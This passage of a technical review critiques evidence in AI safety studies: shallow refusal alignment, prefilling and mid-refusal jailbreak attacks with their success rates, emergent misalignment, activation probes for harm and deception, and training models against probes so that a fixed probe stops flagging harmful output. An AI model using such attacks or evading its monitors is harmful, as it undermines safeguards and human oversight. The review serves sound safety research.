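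Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights, but they did not measure forgetting. Counting changed weights also ignores how much each one changed. In a model with a million weights, changing 1% of them by 0.01 each moves the model 100 times as far, in straight-line distance, as changing all of them by 0.00001. Measuring forgetting in the SGD and AdamW models would be a good test of the hypothesis, because the models have similar scores but very different numbers of changed weights. If both forgot the same amount, the number of changed weights would be unlikely to explain forgetting.

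A low count of changed weights is weak evidence that a model is still safe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.01% is about 800,000 weights, and the SGD run shows that changing that many can produce the same reasoning scores as changing about 700 million. A similarly small set of changes might weaken refusals of harmful requests. Developers need to test the model's behavior to find out whether earlier safety training has survived.

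## Gradient norms as evidence about safety training

Several studies use gradient norms to explain why safety training works or fails. Some measure where in a response the gradients are large and conclude that refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens. Others measure when in a training run they are large and interpret a high norm as a sign that a model resists harmful training or is going through a sudden internal change.

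### Refusals that depend on their first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call a model's alignment *shallow* if safety training has mainly changed its first few output tokens. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

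If an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, a safety-trained model often continues it. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so 42% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57% after 40. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and recorded the loss and gradient norm at each token position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens. Six steps of training raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The researchers attribute the large early norms to the high starting loss at those positions, and suggest that these norms make safety training easy to undo.

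Gradient norms add little information beyond the loss. If a model assigns the target token probability p, the gradient of that token's loss with respect to the logits has a norm between 1 − p and √2·(1 − p). The norm is 0.99 to 1.40 when p is 0.01, but only 0.10 to 0.14 when p is 0.9. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so a large gradient there is almost guaranteed.

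Two interventions provide stronger evidence. The first changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, with a much weaker constraint on later tokens. Training on the harmful answers raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned three harmless tasks, although its score on math problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This is good evidence that the attack works mainly by changing the first few tokens. It doesn't show that large gradients are the reason, because the constraint would protect those tokens however large their gradients were.

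The other intervention trained the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. The training data mixed ordinary answers to harmless requests with refusals of harmful ones. About half of the refusal examples began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. This training raised the KL divergence at later tokens and cut the success rate of the 40-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%.

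### Why later tokens might learn little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for shallow alignment. Their argument has four steps:

1. Once a response is under way, the base model is almost certain of each next token, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. Beyond some position, the probability of the next token exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is small.
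2. A softmax that is almost certain barely responds to changes in its logits. If C limits how fast the logits change with the weights, the gradient of a late token's log-probability is shorter than C·√(2ε)/(1 − ε).
3. Early tokens therefore supply most of the gradient in supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
4. Late predictions also barely respond to updates that come from early tokens. They stay almost certain after each small step, so the argument applies again at the next one.

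With ε at 0.01, the limit in the second step is 0.14C, which is small. But Lyu and colleagues found that the average probabilities base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to late tokens were closer to 0.5 than to 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and treat the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

The bound is no longer useful under this weaker assumption. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 2C, but no token's gradient can be longer than √2·C, or about 1.41C, whatever its probability. If late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their gradients with respect to the logits also have an average length of at least 0.5. In a refusal with five early tokens and 300 late ones, the late tokens could easily supply most of the total.

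A different version of the argument might work. Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to "request" and "question" as the next word of a refusal, and the training data contain each equally often. Each example has a sizable gradient, but the two gradients point in opposite directions and cancel on average. Training on late tokens would then change the model little because its predictions already match the data, even though they are uncertain. To test this, an experimenter would average the gradient at each position over many examples before taking its norm. Lyu and colleagues don't report gradient norms by position.

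### Making later tokens surprising

If predictable tokens keep safety training shallow, training on refusals that the model doesn't expect should make it deeper. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, always with a refusal as the target:

- Ordinary training paired harmful requests with refusals.
- Prefill training placed 50 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.
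- Insertion training cut a refusal short, inserted 50 harmful tokens, and asked for the refusal again. From 32 random cutting points, it used the one where the model most favored continuing the harmful text.

They then attacked each model by placing harmful text either at the start of its response or partway through a refusal. The table gives the attacks' success rates with 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

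| Training | Start, 25 | Start, 100 | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Prefill | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The mid-refusal attacks show that a model can switch to a harmful answer after it has started to refuse, so the opening words aren't the only weak point.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training examples affects robustness, but weak evidence about gradients. Prefill and insertion training let the model practice the behavior that the attacks test, so they would probably help even if late-token gradients had never been small. The scoring may also favor them. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of common refusals, so a model that produced such a phrase and then complied would count as safe.

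A sharper test would be to train a model on refusals whose later text is surprising but harmless, such as unusual advice, with no harmful text to recover from. These refusals should also help against attacks if large gradients on late tokens make training deep, but should do little if the model needs practice recovering from harmful text.

### Position or predictability

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes weak gradients at late tokens to their position in the sequence. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which is supposed to dilute their gradients. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that affect them are supposed to receive gradients from many more terms of the loss.

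Both parts are doubtful for a transformer. The loss on the 200th token passes back through the same number of layers as the loss on the first. The same weights also process every position, so early tokens have no separate weights to receive the extra gradients. The recovery examples also count against a strong version of this account, because the model learned from 256 harmful requests to begin refusing as late as 100 tokens into a response.

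Bach and colleagues define gradient size by position but support their account mainly with the models' outputs. They count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does, and treat them as signs of unfinished learning. But each model's probabilities sum to one, so any change in them leaves some tokens base-favored. Safety training that made harmful words less likely would therefore make those words base-favored.

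Their training method, which penalizes tokens the base model favors, reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0% to 0.5%. Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples reduced it to 0.8% in the same comparison, so the result doesn't favor the positional explanation.

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by comparing the gradients of early and late tokens that have the same probability. Position matters if late gradients are still smaller; otherwise, predictability explains the difference. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious about the broader idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations, treating such accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

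### Does the explanation depend on plain gradient descent?

Lyu and colleagues prove their theorem for plain gradient descent but train with AdamW. The second and third steps of their argument describe the gradient at given weights, so they don't depend on the optimizer. The fourth step depends on it, because that step requires the weights to move only a short distance.

The theorem keeps the total distance the weights move below a fixed limit by requiring a smaller learning rate for runs with more steps. AdamW can move the weights much further at the same learning rate. In a model with 7 billion weights and a gradient norm of 1, an AdamW step that moves every weight by the full learning rate is about 84,000 times as long as the gradient descent step.

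The proof uses only the length of each step, so it would extend to an AdamW run that stayed within the distance limit. Whether a real run does so depends on constants that are hard to measure, such as C. AdamW also takes relatively large steps on weights with small gradients. If some weights matter mainly for late tokens, this would partly undo the concentration on early ones. To see how much the optimizer matters, one could train the same model with SGD and with AdamW until both had changed the first five tokens equally, then compare the KL divergence at later tokens.

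### What a per-token KL plot can show

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a per-token KL plot to argue that its method produces deep alignment. The method uses GRPO with several safety rewards to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The KL divergence from the base model was high throughout the response on safety data, but low on general data.

The plot shows that the model's predictions changed throughout the response, but not that they became safer. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and training swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is 1.76 whether the choice is between refusing and complying or between "but" and "however".

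The method also changes how the model writes. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on responses that assess a request, identify and justify any harmful intent, refuse, and suggest an alternative. The rewards then required an explicit safety assessment. A model that follows this structure will differ from its base model at many positions on harmful requests, regardless of how it would continue after a harmful opening. A useful control would be to train a model to use a similar structure for a judgment unrelated to safety, such as whether a request is polite, and measure how much of the KL divergence remains.

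In Bach and colleagues' work, a higher KL divergence from the base model partly follows from the method. One version leaves the weights unchanged and, during generation, lowers the logits of tokens that the base model prefers, which pushes the output away from that model. KL divergence rose from about 1.8 to 10 at early positions and from about 0.5 to 6 at later ones. The same change cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, which is much better evidence of safety than the rise in KL divergence.

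Sun and colleagues also report behavioral evidence. Their 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.4% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, up from 53.2% for its base model. This supports a claim of robustness to disguised requests, but testing a claim about depth would require attacks that place harmful text at different points in the response.

### Norms and spikes in emergent misalignment

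*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether it could be switched on and off. They built a dataset of 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and trained LoRA matrices on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases. Some runs trained on risky advice, then safe, then risky again, while others started with safe advice. The batch size was 2, but they report 40 examples in five steps, which implies that each update combined several batches.

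Gradient norms were lower in the safe phase than in the risky phases before and after it. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment and so need larger updates on risky data. Because the norms rose again in the third phase, a steady decline over training can't explain the pattern.

Qi and colleagues interpret large gradient norms the opposite way, as a reason safety training is easy to undo. Their interpretation fits the mathematics of SGD better, since larger gradients mean larger steps, but Adam and AdamW largely cancel a consistent difference in gradient size. A large norm does not show that the model is resisting training under any of these optimizers.

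Rao and colleagues measured behavior by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and having a judge model score them. In the first experiments, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and a third phase of training, on risky advice, did not misalign it again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could be misaligned again. They don't report gradient norms for the matched data, so length could also explain part of the difference in norms.

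Answer length can affect the gradient norm even when content doesn't matter. Suppose the average gradient has a squared length of 1, and the gradients of single tokens have a variance of 400 around that average. If the loss averages over tokens, an update on eight answers of 50 tokens each has a typical norm of √(1 + 400/400), or 1.41. With answers of 200 tokens, it is √(1 + 400/1,600), or 1.12. The norm falls by about a fifth although the average gradient is the same. Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, so the effect could be smaller.

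Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden internal transition. They say a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes in a similar setup. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they saw no clear spike in the gradient norm except one near step 200, which they consider spurious.

They then measured turns in the path of the LoRA weights by comparing the weight change over the five steps before each point with the change over the five steps after it. The score is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but misalignment did not change at that point. In later phases the score rose and fell many times, whether the model's behavior was getting better or worse. Noise could cause some of these swings, because successive random movements score near zero on average, well above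 the −1 of a straight path.

This is useful evidence against treating every spike as a sign of misalignment, but it comes from one model. Rao and colleagues also compare the spike from a small LoRA setup with behavior scores from a larger one, although they report similar patterns in both.

### Rival causes of a difference in norms

Before attributing a difference in norms to resistance, an experimenter would need to rule out simpler causes. The easiest way is to compute the gradients on both datasets at a single checkpoint, without training on either, which removes any effect of the order of the training phases.

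| Rival cause | Why it changes the norm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Averaging over more tokens reduces noise | Match the number of tokens and measure the norms again |
| Starting loss | Tokens that the model finds unlikely have larger gradients | Compare with harmless text that has the same starting loss |
| Predictability of the text | Stock phrases have small gradients, while varied wording keeps them larger even after training | Write both sets of answers in the same style, and compare tokens of equal probability |
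| Noise | A small batch adds sampling error to the logged norm | Measure at two batch sizes and separate the signal from the noise |

The starting loss is an especially plausible cause here, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already learned to give sensible advice and probably assigned lower probability to risky answers than to safe ones. Recipes written in an unusual dialect might produce equally large gradients for the same reason, and this would not be evidence that the model was resisting recipes.

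An experimenter could also test resistance through behavior, by comparing how many risky examples it takes to make half of the model's answers misaligned with how many examples it takes to teach an equally unfamiliar but harmless habit to the same extent. If the two sets of training answers have the same length and starting loss, and the risky behavior takes many more examples, the model resists misalignment in a sense that the gradient norm can't establish.

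## What probes on internal activations show

Gradient norms and counts of changed weights describe how training altered a model's weights, but not what the model now represents. To study that, researchers often train probes on its activations, the vectors each layer computes as the model processes text.

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs texts labeled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless" through the model and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. Keeping the model's own weights fixed, the researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for one class and negative for the other, and tests the probe on held-out texts. If w is (2, −1) and b is −1, an activation of (3, 1) scores 4 and an activation of (1, 3) scores −2.

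If 90% of the texts are harmless, a classifier that labels every text harmless is right 90% of the time. Many papers therefore report the AUC, the probability that a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. For example, a probe could probably read from a model's activations whether a request starts with a capital letter, even if capitalization has no effect on whether the model refuses.

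### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer that is already in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be category 12. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

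In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 19.8 points. A second probe that scored 93% and 55% would have a selectivity of 38 points. Its result would be better evidence about the activations despite the lower accuracy, because the probe is less able to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

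Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting*, the probe with 19.8 points looked like the least selective one, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can only be due to the probe. Activations usually identify the current word, which makes it easier to learn an arbitrary label for each word.

A control is most useful when it targets the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations from different points in a chain of reasoning would succeed in a patching test. Activations from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC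 averaged 0.284 higher than the control probes' on one model and 0.263 higher on another, so the real probes used information other than position. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the most likely shortcuts are length, style and the dataset each request came from.

### Testing by removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether a model uses the properties a probe can read from its activations. They removed a property from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to those predictions.

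The simplest way to remove a property is to erase the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the direction is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This can fail because the property is still readable from other directions, or because the erased direction also carried unrelated information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. A researcher can check for leftover information by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still succeeds, unchanged behavior is little evidence that the model doesn't need the property.

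### DPO and the toxic neurons

One of the best-studied probe-based explanations concerns DPO's effect on toxic text. It focuses on neurons in a transformer's MLP layers. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the input, and a value vector, which is the same for every input. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the model's running state. If a value vector points toward swear words, a higher activation makes swear words more likely.

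Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, attributed DPO's reduction of toxic output to weaker activation of a few "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on four models. They trained a probe on each model's final layer to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and every probe exceeded 91% accuracy. They defined the toxic neurons as the 256 whose value vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction.

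Yang and colleagues then used activation patching: in the model before DPO, they set the activations of the chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and left the rest of the model alone. They had each version continue 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
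| Before DPO | 0.496 | 0.545 |
| After DPO | 0.241 | 0.210 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| Four larger groups patched | 0.278 | 0.139 |
| Activations edited without DPO | 0.241 | 0.203 |

DPO lowered Llama's score by 0.255. Patching the toxic neurons lowered it by 0.008, or 3.1% of DPO's effect. That share was 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and 23.9% in GPT-2 Medium, the model behind the original claim. Llama's 256 toxic neurons are well under 0.1% of its MLP neurons, so their effect is large for their number, but they can't be the main explanation for DPO's effect.

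For the replacement account, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributed to the toxic direction before and after DPO. The contribution fell for slightly more than half of the neurons and rose for the others. They sorted the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, based on whether the value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. Toxicity falls when activations decrease in neurons that point toward it or increase in neurons that point away from it.

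Patching all four groups produced about 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama and 121% in GPT-2. The groups are large, with 239,460 neurons in Llama. As Yang and colleagues explain, the patch can outperform DPO because it includes the changes that reduce toxicity and leaves out those that increase it. The patch also worsened a measure of general text quality more than DPO did.

The original 2024 account covers only neurons that point toward toxicity and have positive activations. In Llama, patching all of these neurons whose contribution fell, about 61,000, also gave a score of 0.488, no better than patching 256. This is strong evidence against that account.

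The effect of patching a neuron group can depend on what else has been patched. When Yang and colleagues patched Llama's four groups cumulatively, one at a time, the toxicity score fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113, although the groups are nearly equal in size. Either the groups added later matter more, or the changes reinforce one another, in which case patching the toxic neurons alone understates their contribution. It would help to run the reverse experiment, restoring the toxic neurons' old activations in the model after DPO and measuring how much of the toxicity returns.

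The replacement account also relies on a probe, whose direction determines which group each neuron belongs to. On GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried describing toxicity with three directions instead of one. Many value vectors then pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so the groups were no longer well defined. But their main evidence comes from patching, which changes the text the model produces. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the probe-based selection adds.

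### What reproducing an effect proves

The patching experiment shows that certain activation changes are enough to produce most or all of the reduction in toxicity. Because DPO made these changes, the experiment is good evidence about how the finished model differs from the original, but much weaker evidence about how training produced the difference. A neuron's activation depends on the weights in all the layers before it, and patching bypasses those weights. The value vectors hardly changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after.

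Yang and colleagues also edited activations without using anything from the DPO model. They chose the 55% of neurons in each group that were most closely aligned with the probe and changed their activations by 1% in the less toxic direction. This matched DPO on Llama and slightly beat it on GPT-2. In another version, they replaced the probe with a direction computed from five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace". Editing 60% of neurons this way lowered Llama's score to 0.258.

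They say these results validate their understanding of DPO. The results confirm that many small shifts can lower toxicity, but reaching the same score by a different method is not evidence of how training reached it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws a similar distinction for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences behavior, but it doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

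A more informative experiment would intervene during training by running DPO with a penalty that keeps the toxic neurons' activations at their original values. If toxicity fell just as far, DPO would not need to change those activations to reduce toxicity, although it might still reduce toxicity that way without the penalty.

### Features that the probe weights and the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe relies on with what affects the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384, called features.

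They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%.

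The experiments found a smaller gap between probes and behavior than the title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behavior. Sixteen features chosen by both their alignment with that direction and their activation changed 17.6%, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features in the same test. Alignment alone is misleading because some well-aligned features are hardly active. For example, a feature with an alignment of 10 and an activation of 0.1 adds 1 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 2 and an activation of 3 adds 6.

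The experiment is good evidence against explaining a model from a probe's weights alone. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features. They studied mainly one layer of one model. Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

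### The evidence behind Alignment-Weighted DPO

Hu and colleagues used probes and removed attention heads to argue that current safety training is shallow and doesn't depend on reasoning. Several details make this evidence weaker than it first appears.

The harmful prompts came from two collections of unsafe requests, and the harmless ones came from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions. A probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly by style or topic, without detecting harm. A harder test would use prompts with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

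For reasoning, they trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. Accuracy was near 50% throughout the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only in later layers. From those first 11 layers, they then selected the 10% of heads with the highest accuracy and called them critical for reasoning. Each probe had about 300 test examples, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.9 points. Even if none of the hundreds of heads carried information about which answers were correct, the top tenth would score above roughly 54%. The selection may therefore consist largely of heads that scored well by chance.

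Disabling these heads reduced question-answering accuracy far more than safety scores. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while its share of safe responses to the safety prompts fell from 100% to 99.6%. Two larger or newer Llama models showed the same pattern. But disabling any early heads might have the same effect, and another model judged safety, so an incoherent response could count as safe. Useful controls would be to disable an equal number of random heads in the same layers and to check whether the damaged model still answers harmless requests.

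These tests also used existing chat models, not models trained with Alignment-Weighted DPO, so they provide evidence about the diagnosis but not about why the new method works. The diagnosis does imply, however, that if the new method makes refusals depend on reasoning, disabling heads that really are needed for reasoning should make its models less safe.

### Probes after further training

A change in a probe's direction during training can be weak evidence that training changed how the model represents the property, as Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

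The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest figures are averages over eight separate test groups, whose probes shared most of their training data, and losses of a few hundredths remain possible for some models.

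A 30° rotation should do limited damage to an old probe's performance. If the two classes form equal round clouds, the old probe keeps a share of their separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% at 30°. If a probe trained on the new model would reach an AUC of 0.90, the old one would then reach about 0.87. On the models trained on written reasoning, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

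Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the models trained on written reasoning, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated more in every model family. The safety direction's rotation is therefore not evidence that training specifically targeted safety.

In principle, a direction in a model's activations can rotate by any angle without changing the model's outputs. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer activations only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Suppose an activation of (3, 1) and an output weight vector of (2, 0) give a logit of 6. Rotating both by 90° gives (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and the logit is still 6, but a probe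 that reads the first coordinate would now get −1 instead of 3.

A probe trained on an earlier version of a model can fail on a later version even though the information is still there. Barez and colleagues note that probes trained at one point in training tend to get worse at another. Tsatsos's results show that this decline can be small, but they come from two groups of base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Retraining the probe on the new model is the simplest way to tell whether the information was lost or is now represented along a different direction.

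### What probes do well

Probes take little compute to train and run, and they can detect differences that simple text classifiers miss. On XSTest, the base-model probes needed just 450 labeled prompts to reach AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier using only the prompt's text reached 0.728. Probes can also help researchers find directions worth testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Yang and colleagues lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.335 by subtracting the probe's direction from the final layer.

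A probe's advantage over a text classifier may not hold on other data. On the second set of prompts in Tsatsos's study, the probes' AUC was 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier's was 0.640. The probes flagged 59–81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the models trained on written reasoning, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts. AUC does not show this kind of change because it measures how the probe ranks prompts, not how many cross its threshold.

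### Probes as training signals

A probe's score becomes harder to interpret once a developer trains the model to lower it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily complied with harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote responses, a probe scored the model's activations for harmfulness, and the loss penalized high scores. A KL penalty limited other changes.

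With a fixed probe, the loss went to zero, but the responses' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless responses had shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the probe's boundary. Suppose harmful responses average +2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe no longer flags the typical harmful response, although the two classes are as far apart as before.

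The paper's main method instead updated the probe after every training step. Harmfulness then fell substantially, and general abilities stayed close to their original level. In a separate experiment, training against updated probes raised a 14-billion-parameter model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. This is good causal evidence that updating the probe makes it a better training signal.

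The harmfulness result was less clear than the score suggests, because at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals and many were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The loss only trained the models to produce activations on the harmless side of the boundary, so it didn't specify what a good response should be.

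New probes trained on the finished models could still detect harmfulness, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99. The paper concludes that training against probes doesn't necessarily prevent later monitoring. This is encouraging, but the main test used existing labeled responses, so it shows that the models still represent harm in other people's text, not that a probe would catch a trained model hiding its own intentions.

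The new probes worked about as well on the models trained against a fixed probe as on those trained with updates. With a single linear probe, the AUCs were 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama after fixed-probe training, and 0.87 and 0.90 after training with updates. The models trained with updates were much less harmful, but the accuracy of a new probe did not reflect this difference.
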